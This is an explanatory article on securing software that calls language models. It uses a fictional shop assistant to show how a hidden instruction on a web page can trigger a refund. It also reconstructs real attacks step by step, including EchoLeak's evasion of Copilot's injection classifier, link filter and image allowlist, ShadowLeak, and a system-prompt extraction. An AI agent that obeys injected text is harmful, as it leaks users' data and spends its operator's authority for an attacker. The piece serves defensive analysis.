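# Application security for software that contains AI models

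## What changes when a program calls a language model

Application security is the branch of computer security that deals with weaknesses in programs themselves, such as a web shop that shows one customer another customer's orders. Its methods were developed for software whose behaviour a reviewer can work out by reading the code. Many programs, called LLM-integrated applications, now send text to a large language model (LLM) and use the output in their own logic. An LLM is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Some of these applications only summarise documents or draft replies, while others send email or move money. The older methods still suit most of their code, but work poorly where a model's output determines what the program does next.

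### How reviewers check ordinary software

A shop might have a web form for refunds. The customer enters an order number, and a function checks the order and returns the money. Before release, the developers draw up a threat model, a structured account of what the system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what stops them. One entry would be a customer who claims a refund on somebody else's order. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) recommend threat modeling early because it guides later checks. It can identify small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, that deserve a close human reading.

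That reading is code review. The reviewer opens the refund function and checks whether it requires authorisation when it should and whether it checks its input. Static analysis, the automated examination of source code without running it, covers the whole program more shallowly and can point to the file and line of a suspected flaw. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers run the program on test cases that reach at least 80% of its statements, and use a fuzzer, a tool that generates huge numbers of inputs to try to cause a failure. Specialists may then carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, and report what they find. Developers patch the flaws and keep a test for each one so that they notice if it comes back. The work continues after release, and NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the institute's Secure Software Development Framework, makes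 responding to vulnerabilities in released software one of its four groups of practices.

All of this assumes that behaviour follows from code, and that code changes only when someone edits it. If the refund function compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer, it will do so tomorrow and for every customer, however they phrase their complaint. Developers can trace a finding to a line of code, and a patch to that line stays in force. Black and colleagues state part of this assumption when they say that verification presupposes standard language semantics and a reliable environment for running the program. They exclude machine-learning code because it needs specialised testing. The assumption is a little idealised, since the libraries a program uses also change, but people edit those too, and a developer can usually keep using a fixed version.

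### One email through a support assistant

Suppose the fictional shop replaces its form with a support assistant that reads customer emails, looks up orders, fetches web pages and issues refunds of up to $100. A customer writes that the lamp from order 4417 arrived broken and links to a page with photographs.

The program starts with a prompt template, a fixed text in which the developers describe the job, the refund policy and the available tools, and leave gaps for the details of the case. Ordinary code fills the gaps with the date, the customer's name and the full text of the email. It also searches the shop's help pages and pastes in the passages that best match the question, in this case a paragraph on breakages. The program then sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

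The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out. The model cannot query the order database itself, so it outputs a request to look up order 4417. The program runs the query with the shop's credentials, appends the result (one lamp, $38, delivered on Tuesday) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output might be a request to fetch the page the customer linked to, and the program adds the text of that page to the prompt as well. The model then requests a refund of $38. The refund function rejects any amount above $100, so it pays this one. In a final call, the model writes the email to the customer. In many applications the tools run on outside servers, which the program reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

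Most of this machinery is conventional. A reviewer can read the refund function and confirm the $100 limit, and *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by the security firm NVISO, acknowledges that traditional tests still work on the input checks, authentication and rate limits around a model. However, no line of code determines whether this customer should get $38. Reviewers also need to examine how the program assembles the prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this step as a security boundary in its own right, because assumptions about trust accumulate unnoticed wherever a program retrieves, transforms and reuses text. By the time the assistant requests the refund, its prompt combines text from the developers, the customer and whoever controls the web page.

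Writers on AI security often put the trouble down to non-determinism, the ability to give different outputs for the same input. NVISO blames the poor fit of older testing on AI's "non-deterministic nature and dynamic attack surfaces", and Microsoft calls leftover risk "an expected property of non-determinism". The word is carrying too much. The assistant differs from the refund form in four ways:

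- Its outputs vary between runs.
- No source code describes what the model does with its input.
- The model chooses the order of actions at run time.
- Instructions and data arrive in the same text.

Only the variation between runs is non-determinism, and it is the one that engineers know best how to reduce.

### Why the same email can get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature:

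P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would be chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 100% and the choice stops being random.

In practice, a temperature of zero does not make the answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

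The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, so the scores shift very slightly when the server is busy. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer builds on the swapped token. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang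 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another serving program, where 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

Developers who use a hosted model have less control over its output than those who run the model themselves. Microsoft warns users of its hosted models that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draw, does not guarantee identical output. Temperature has no effect on some models. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, lists it among the settings that have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes similar documentation from DeepSeek about its reasoning model. If developers don't set a temperature, the provider's default applies. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) points out that this default differs between providers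 and may change.

The provider can also change the model, or the filters and hidden instructions around it, without any change to the application's code. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offered identifiers with a version attached, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind an identifier was the one the provider had evaluated. For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly one-letter prompts to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and compared the probabilities returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. The two providers that answered their questions would not discuss the details, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from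 new hardware.

Pinning a model version helps only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-codex. A replacement may treat the same request differently. With GPT-6.2, for example, OpenAI changed how its API handles the field for top-level instructions. Developers therefore can't assume that a program will behave the same way until they edit it.

Conventional software can also behave inconsistently. If a customer presses the refund button twice in quick succession, two copies of the function may both check for an earlier refund, find none, and pay, depending on millisecond differences in timing. Black and colleagues advise developers of multi-threaded software to use scanners that detect such race conditions, and they warn that failures of this kind are hard to trace. But the flaw is in the code, between the check and the payment, and a lock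 that makes the second request wait will fix it permanently. With the assistant, the decision about whether a refund is due can itself vary, and there is no code for that decision that developers could inspect for a flaw.

### No code for the decision, and no fixed order of steps

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The weights are as fixed between updates as any program, but nobody can read a refund policy from them. The prompt template is the nearest thing to source code, but its sentences do not bind the model the way a condition binds a program. "Refund only items that arrived damaged" makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. If a developer adds "be generous to loyal customers", a reviewer sees a one-line change but cannot work out from it which refunds will now go through. Static analysis can trace the customer's email to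 the model call and trace the output from there, but it has nothing to read in between.

Patching is also harder. NVISO describes an unnamed team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known tricks, but two days after launch a user got the instructions out with an untested variation on one of those tricks. The team had no faulty line of code to fix. It could add the new wording to its tests, but the next variation would again be a new input. This is one anecdote from a firm that sells security testing, though the problem follows directly from how the system works.

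The code no longer fixes the sequence of steps either. Developers wrote the refund form to find the order, check the owner and then pay. The assistant is an agent, an LLM-integrated application in which the model chooses which actions to take, and in what order, to finish a task. With three tools, there are three possible first calls, nine sequences of two calls, and 363 sequences of one to five calls, not counting the different order numbers, web addresses and amounts they can contain. Most are harmless, but two calls that the shop allows, and that would each pass review alone, can together leak customer data. If the assistant looks up an order and then fetches a web address that contains the customer's street and house number, whoever runs that website receives them.

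Users of ordinary websites, like agents, can make requests in an order nobody foresaw, so a well-built online shop checks each request separately. This practice also applies to agents, but the permissions differ. A visitor's requests run with the visitor's own permissions, while the shop's assistant makes calls with the shop's permissions, in response to text partly written by strangers.

### Instructions and data in one text

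Suppose the page the customer linked to contains a note, in white text on a white background, that a supervisor has approved a $100 refund on order 4417 and that the assistant should issue it at once. The program pastes the note into the prompt along with the rest of the page. If the model then requests the refund, the attack has succeeded. The note is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or web page.

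The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. The usual defence is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. It only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers can mark a web page as data, and companies can train models to prioritise marked instructions. Both measures make attacks harder, but David C thinks they try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that the problem may never be fully fixed.

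David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a commercial computer service. The service's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

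Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The solution was to give it a separate token of authority, called a capability, for each file, so that it would never apply its own rights to a file name supplied by a user. The support assistant also acts for two parties, the shop and the sender of the email. But the compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, while the assistant receives everyone's words in a single text, from which the model produces the request to pay. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy".

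### If every answer were repeatable

The white-on-white note would still work if the shop removed all variation from the model's output. The shop could do this by running its own copy of a fixed model at temperature zero, with calculations that don't depend on batch size. This is feasible today, though it is slower, and it would let staff replay an incident exactly and make a test that failed once fail every time. It would also make the attack more dependable, since a prompt that once produced an undeserved refund would produce it on every attempt. NVISO, which emphasizes non-determinism, acknowledges that a fixed seed and a temperature of zero help with repeat tests but that an attacker can still manipulate the model.

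Repeatability also applies only to identical text, and customers' emails vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often answers differed at temperature zero. For a small open model, llama3.1-8b, the share of distinct answers was about 9% when the prompt stayed the same and 27% when the researchers altered it. For gpt-4o-mini, it rose from 24% to 57%. With perfect repeatability, an unchanged prompt would always produce the same answer, but the shop still could not predict the answer to the next customer's wording, and it would have no source code in which to look it up.

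A program can be random and still be immune to injection. If the shop's program drew lots each morning to award vouchers, nobody could predict the winners, but no email could influence the draw because the program would never read it. The assistant is open to injection because it reads strangers' text and can act on it with the shop's authority. David C suggests estimating the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Here, the attacker could look up any order the assistant can, reach any web address it can, and issue the refunds it can, up to $100 each.

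## Why AI systems are deployed before security review catches up

The shop could put its support assistant online this week and ask a security specialist to review it next month. Surveys suggest that about a third of organisations have no process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, though that share has fallen quickly. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and it covers how common the problem is more than what causes it.

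### How many organisations check first

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% in the 2025 edition. The 64% consists of 40% who review their AI tools periodically and 24% who do so once. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries, answered between August and October 2025, and included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The World Economic Forum produced the report with the consulting firm Accenture, and the partners of its cybersecurity centre include Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products.

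A firm that reviews only two of its ten AI tools could truthfully say it has a review process, whatever those reviews cover. Nearly 40% of the sample are security chiefs, who probably work at organisations that take security more seriously than most, so the true share with a process may well be lower than 64%.

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report covers only organisations that have had a breach. The latest edition, summarised in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), examines 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. Of the 602 organisations, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Among those with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper AI access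 controls, which ComplexDiscovery describes as role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models. The previous year's figure was 97%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

The 92% is hard to compare with the figure for all 602 organisations, 40% of which applied access controls to AI models and data. "Proper" controls are a higher standard than any controls at all, and people whose AI system has just leaked data are unlikely to call its controls proper. If the two questions did measure the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one, which would be a strong association.

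IBM's data also seem to contradict the World Economic Forum's. The share of breached organisations with strict approval processes for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes this as the share that required IT approval before deployment. Both trends could be real, since a company can assess a tool without giving the assessor power to stop it. But IBM's drop may only be a result of sampling, because Ponemon chooses a new set of organisations by judgement each year.

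In the third survey, reported in Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said that others had overridden them. TrendAI, the company's AI security brand, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Sapio Research (Trend Micro, *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise*, 2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks*, words the item a little differently, as pressure to approve AI initiatives that posed potential security or compliance risks. Almost any AI project poses a potential risk, so a manager could say yes after being hurried once over a meeting-summary tool, or after resisting the pressure and ordering a review.

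### How far to trust a security vendor's survey

A sponsor can get a result that suits it without inventing numbers, because it chooses the questions and which answers to put in the headline. IBM's report, for example, put the share of breached organisations without AI governance at 68%, up from 63%. ComplexDiscovery breaks this down into 35% with no policy, down from 41%, and 33% still writing one, up from 22%. The same data would have supported a headline saying that fewer organisations had no policy, although the share with a finished policy also fell, from 37% to 32%.

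Reports from organizations with nothing to sell can also overstate a result. The World Economic Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. Respondents were only asked whether each risk on a list had increased, decreased or stayed the same. AI vulnerabilities had the highest share of "increased" answers, at 87%, but respondents did not compare how fast the risks were growing.

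Surveys like these show that unreviewed AI is common, but they are poor evidence of exactly how common it is. A change from one year to another means little unless the question and the type of respondent stayed the same. Results are somewhat more trustworthy when they don't help the survey's sponsor sell something.

### What penetration testers find, and what gets fixed

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* is an outside analysis of test records from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and published the report with Cyentia. It covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and LLM tests high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test.

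A year earlier, Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) gave the same 32% for serious findings but a fix rate of only 21%, compared with 69% across all types of test. Among serious AI findings that customers did fix, the time to resolve was 19 days in the 2025 report and 36 days in Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

The gap between 32% and 12% could exist even if AI applications contain no more serious flaws than other software. Suppose a tester reports 25 weaknesses in an ordinary web shop, three of them serious, and six in a support assistant, two of them serious. The assistant has the higher share of serious weaknesses, 33% against 12%, but the web shop has a larger number of them. Tests of AI applications may find fewer of the minor faults that are common in reports on ordinary websites.

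The number of AI findings may also be small. In Cobalt's 2026 breakdown, 37.6% of them are prompt injection and 0.5% are insecure plug-in design and model theft, with half of that last group rated severe. The smallest total that fits all the percentages in the breakdown is about 400 findings, though multiples of that would also fit. If the headline figures come from about 400 findings, about 130 of those were high-risk, and the 17-point rise in the fix rate is about 22 more fixes.

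The applications Cobalt tested may not be typical, and this could bias the results in either direction. Organisations that pay for an AI test may be more careful than average, in which case untested applications are worse. Or they may send Cobalt only the applications that already worry them. The fix rate alone also doesn't show how many of the tested applications were in use, or whether anyone attacked them, although Cobalt describes unfixed flaws as "rotting in production".

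Cobalt's 2025 and 2026 reports probably share many tests, since the first pooled AI tests from 2022 onwards and the second covers five years. Cobalt argues that the steady ratio of high-risk findings proves it was not an artefact of the first year, but the ratio would change little anyway if the data overlap.

Cobalt attributes the longer repair time to customers fixing the easy flaws first and then starting on harder ones. This could raise the average even as customers fix more flaws. If a team fixes two flaws in 19 days each and then two harder ones in 53 days each, it has doubled the number fixed, but its average has risen from 19 days to 36. But pooled data could produce the same pattern even if customers had not moved on to harder flaws, because every extra year gives them time to close old findings, and each late repair raises both the fix rate and the average time. Cobalt also calls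 the 19 days a mean in one report and a median in the other, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Time may also explain part of the low fix rate. Cobalt began testing LLM applications in 2022, so customers have had less time to fix those findings than findings from older kinds of test. But the gap in 2026 was probably too wide for time alone to explain. That year, customers had fixed 77.3% of high-risk findings in APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another.

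### Pressure to release

Competition is the usual explanation for early deployment. Cobalt's 2025 report describes security teams that join a project late and face immense pressure to approve it quickly. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a survey of 450 security professionals, 97% said they were adding AI to their software and services, and 61% wanted a "strategic pause" to adjust their defences, up from 48%.

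None of this links pressure to skipped reviews. If pressure were the main cause, organisations under similar pressure should be about equally unprepared, and the Australian part of TrendAI's survey offers a rough check. In Australia, 66% of business decision-makers had felt pressure, almost exactly the worldwide share, but 64% of organisations had comprehensive AI policies, compared with 38% worldwide. This is only one country, and having a policy doesn't mean reviews take place, but the result suggests that organisations can prepare under pressure. Even so, 68% of Australian respondents said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, compared with 57% worldwide.

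Views are more mixed in studies that let staff answer in their own words. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), a study of product managers at Microsoft, one participant wanted more willingness to slow down for privacy and security, even if it meant giving up an early lead in the market. Another was not very worried because they trusted the company's existing controls. Both were talking mainly about AI in their own work, so their answers are only indirect evidence about products for customers.

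*Organization Matters* (2025) studied red teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find out what harm it can do. It found that resistance and inertia inside organisations often sidelined them, which limited which harms were found and who got to look for them. A company with no competitors could have this problem, and launching later would not solve it.

### AI that arrives without a launch

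Suppose the shop rents a help-desk program, and the supplier's update adds a button that drafts replies with an LLM. Because the shop didn't start a project, nobody there scheduled a security review. The World Economic Forum observes that AI often arrives through updates and new features, and that organisations with few resources find it harder to understand and control.

It is unclear how often such features escape review. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86% of organisations in Cobalt's survey deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software as a top risk. The 86% figure covers vendor tools of every kind. Among chief executives who rated their organisation highly resilient, 70% told the World Economic Forum that they involve security staff in purchasing, compared with 31% of those who rated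 it insufficiently resilient. Both groups are small, since only 105 chief executives took part. A check at purchase would also miss a feature added afterwards. Only the 40% of organisations in the Forum's survey that conduct periodic reviews would have a regular chance to notice it, perhaps months later.

Staff also bring in AI tools without telling anyone, a practice known as shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that shadow AI incidents affected 43% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 sample, up from 20%, while the share that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. In Cobalt's survey, 19% of organisations confirmed an AI security incident, and shadow AI caused 44% of those incidents.

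These figures are large, but much of what they describe is a different problem from releasing software before it has been reviewed. Cobalt's example is a marketing manager who pastes confidential financial data into a public chatbot. That can be a serious leak, but a review of the company's own applications would not have covered it. Shadow AI explains why a security team may not have a complete list of the AI in use, but much less about why a team would release an assistant it built itself, with access to refunds and customers' addresses, before anyone had tested it.

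### Changes that do not look like changes

A company that starts a review only when a developer edits the program's code will miss a reworded prompt template, or a new model behind an unchanged name such as "deepseek-chat". Such changes do happen, but how much they contribute to the lag is unknown. The World Economic Forum's results separate periodic reviews from one-time reviews, but don't show whether a new prompt or model leads to another review. The 24% with a one-time assessment are the most exposed, because they may have assessed a model that the application no longer uses.

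Security staff may not have this kind of change in mind. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. After participants had named difficulties themselves, the interviewers showed them five risks specific to LLMs, including model drift, in which a model's performance worsens or stops fitting the situation over time. The researchers added this step because participants were experts in security and not necessarily in machine learning. The step reflects what the researchers expected and doesn't measure how many participants had overlooked drift.

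### Missing skills and tools

There is plenty of evidence that security teams lack skills, but much of it comes from Cobalt, which sells tests by specialists and so has a commercial interest in the results below. In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 60% of security teams said they needed to get better at testing LLMs, and 78% had found that automated tools missed real flaws. Only 42% planned more testing by humans. The share who felt able to keep up with the security implications of AI fell from 64% to 51% in a year. Business Wire's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (2026), a release about another Cobalt survey, adds that generalist testers often lack the expertise to assess AI systems.

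Sources with less to gain partly support this. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 45% of respondents received training in AI tools from their employer, but the training covered how to use the tools, not how to attack them. In IBM's report, the share of breached organisations that trained employees on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%. The World Economic Forum's figure of 54% with insufficient knowledge or skills concerns a different subject, the use of AI for an organisation's own cyber defence.

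Many of the flaws in AI systems are familiar ones, so a shortage of AI specialists matters less than it would if most were new. Among IBM's respondents who reported breaches of AI models or applications, the most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. In Cobalt's AI tests from 2024, the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4%, while prompt injection accounted for 11.5%. Any competent web tester knows how to look for SQL injection. In many of these cases, the organisation needed the same review it would have given any other program, and either skipped it or did it badly.

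### Flaws that no patch removes and no team owns

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames the low fix rate largely on flaws in the models themselves, which customers often cannot repair. Prompt injection fits this explanation, because the shop can limit what the assistant does but cannot rewrite a model that belongs to another company. It may have to leave the finding open while it waits for its supplier to fix it.

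Cobalt's own figures support this only in part. SQL injection, stored cross-site scripting (in which a website saves an attacker's script and runs it in other visitors' browsers) and the unsafe handling of model output together made up about 44% of the AI findings in 2024. All three are faults in the customer's application, where developers can correct them. Yet customers had fixed only 21% of serious findings. The 44% covers findings of every severity, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the model provider seems unlikely to be responsible for most of the backlog. Prompt injection's share in the 2026 breakdown is more than three times as high as in 2024. Ollmann's account implies that the fix rate should have fallen, but it nearly doubled. Cobalt may have changed its categories between the two reports, which would weaken this objection.

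The 2025 report also gives a simpler reason: many organisations accept the risk. They often put speed to market first if they don't expect a flaw to cause a major breach, a fine or serious damage to their reputation. Someone ought to be responsible for that decision. In IBM's sample, only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI. Respondents could select several practices, so the other 81% did not necessarily keep the teams apart.

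Managers may not know how many security flaws remain unfixed. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of top executives believed that their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security flaws, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work. The question covered flaws in general, not just those in AI systems, but an executive who thinks repairs are on schedule has little reason to delay the next release. Most practitioners (78%) expected the security team to be blamed for an AI incident, presumably even one caused by a model that the team did not choose and could not change.

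### What waiting costs

The lag may partly reflect security chiefs' own priorities. When the World Economic Forum asked which cyber risks concerned them most, chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second. Security chiefs left them out of their top three, which were ransomware, supply chain disruption and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. A security chief with only one specialist available might reasonably have that person check the company's backups before reviewing its chatbot.

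Delaying a useful system can also cost money, and AI for cyber defence is the clearest example. ComplexDiscovery reports that organisations in IBM's study that used security AI and automation extensively had average breach costs of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none, and resolved incidents in 215 days rather than 280. A long review of such a tool could cost more than it saves. However, the comparison may overstate the tools' benefit, because well-run organisations might both buy them and contain breaches faster for other reasons. IBM also sells security automation, which gives it an interest in the result.

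Reviewers can also hold AI to a stricter standard than the evidence warrants. *WhatsCode* (2025) covers 25 months in which WhatsApp used generative AI to write code. AI-written and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but people blamed circumstances for human mistakes and the whole approach for AI mistakes. This created pressure for tougher checks on AI-written code, which may limit useful applications of the AI, according to the study. The finding concerns code that developers can read before release, so it is not evidence against extra scrutiny for an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

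Rules do not always slow adoption, either. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* cites a Google survey in which organisations with acceptable-use policies for AI had 451% higher adoption than those without. Clear permission may encourage hesitant staff to start using AI, though companies that already use it heavily also have more reason to write a policy.

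## What incidents and vulnerability records show

Most published flaws in AI software are of familiar types, and the best-documented harm came from stolen credentials, missing login checks and agents with too much access. Researchers have shown that prompt injection can leak data from widely used products. Since 2026 there has been evidence that criminals are trying it, but there is much less evidence that these attempts have caused losses.

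### Security advisories for 133 packages

When developers of an open-source package learn of a flaw, they can publish an advisory on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advisory lists the affected versions and rates the flaw's severity. It often gives the flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, and its category in CWE, a catalogue of types of weakness. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages, and read each package's documentation to see what it was for. The main purpose of 84 packages, with 226 advisories, was to run or coordinate LLMs. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often support LLMs, such as databases.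 The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with LLMs.

The most common weakness was code injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of the program, with 24 occurrences. Command injection, in which the input becomes part of a command the program issues, had 22 under its general heading and 19 under a narrower one for operating-system commands. Unsafe deserialisation also had 22. Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted data back into objects a program can use, and doing it carelessly lets an attacker's data run code. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of implementation-level weakness specific to LLM systems.

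That conclusion partly reflects the study's method. People who write advisories choose the weakness type from an existing catalogue, so they would usually file a new kind of flaw under the closest existing type. The study is strong evidence that familiar flaws are common in AI software, but weaker evidence that there are no unfamiliar ones.

Shifat and colleagues also looked at how attackers could reach the flaws. Two of them independently labelled 100 advisories chosen at random from the 260 with a clear or possible link to LLMs. They used a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and could give an advisory several labels. Supply chain risks, which come from the models, data, tools and packages that an application depends on, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or freedom than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection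 applied to 18.

Almost any advisory in the sample could count as a supply chain risk to somebody, because each one concerns a package that other developers install. The 44% is therefore not the share of packages that attackers had tampered with. The weakness that most often accompanied the supply chain label was operating-system command injection, an ordinary programming mistake.

Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, ten also had the label for excessive agency, ten had the label for unsafe handling of model output, and seven had all three labels. Suppose the fictional shop's assistant could print a shipping label by running a command that contains the order number. A customer's email causes the model to request a label for an "order number" that is really a second command, and the program runs it with the shop's permissions. A developer would correctly file this flaw as command injection,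 but the filing would not mention the email or the model.

About four-fifths of the advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them. This rate is not comparable to the 38% fix rate for serious AI findings in Cobalt's penetration tests, because developers often hold back an advisory until a fix is ready.

### EchoLeak, a leak without known victims

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three defences.

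Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, so the researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the program retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's text led the model to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed one of the standard ways to write them. The employee would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which browsers fetch automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address passed to it, and the researchers used that service to send the data out.

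Writers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though the employee does have to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It reported no known use of the attack against customers, so there is no measured harm. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but researchers carried it out. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

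A threat model could have exposed most of this route, because Microsoft had already seen a simpler version. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The attack required the user to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. After that, any list of threats to the product should have included Copilot's answers carrying data to an outside address. Testers could then have tried every way of writing a link or an image, and checked whether any approved domain would forward a request elsewhere. Neither check requires knowledge of language models. But no review could have ensured that the classifier would catch every wording of the email.

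ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration from 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. The researchers who demonstrated the flaw reported it in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

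### Langflow and the missing login check

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents through a visual interface. One of its web addresses accepted Python code without requiring a login and checked whether the code was valid. The check kept only the import statements and function definitions, then ran them with Python's `exec` function. Defining a function does not normally run its contents, but it does run any decorators, which are expressions attached to the definition. An attacker could put any command in a decorator and take over the server without involving a language model.

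*Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), an account by the security firm that found the flaw, says the firm's researchers spotted the exposed function within minutes of opening the source code but took longer to work out how to exploit it. The vulnerable code had been in Langflow since its earliest versions, two years before. The firm reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and the developers accepted a fix on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March. By 9 April an exploit was public, and more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet.

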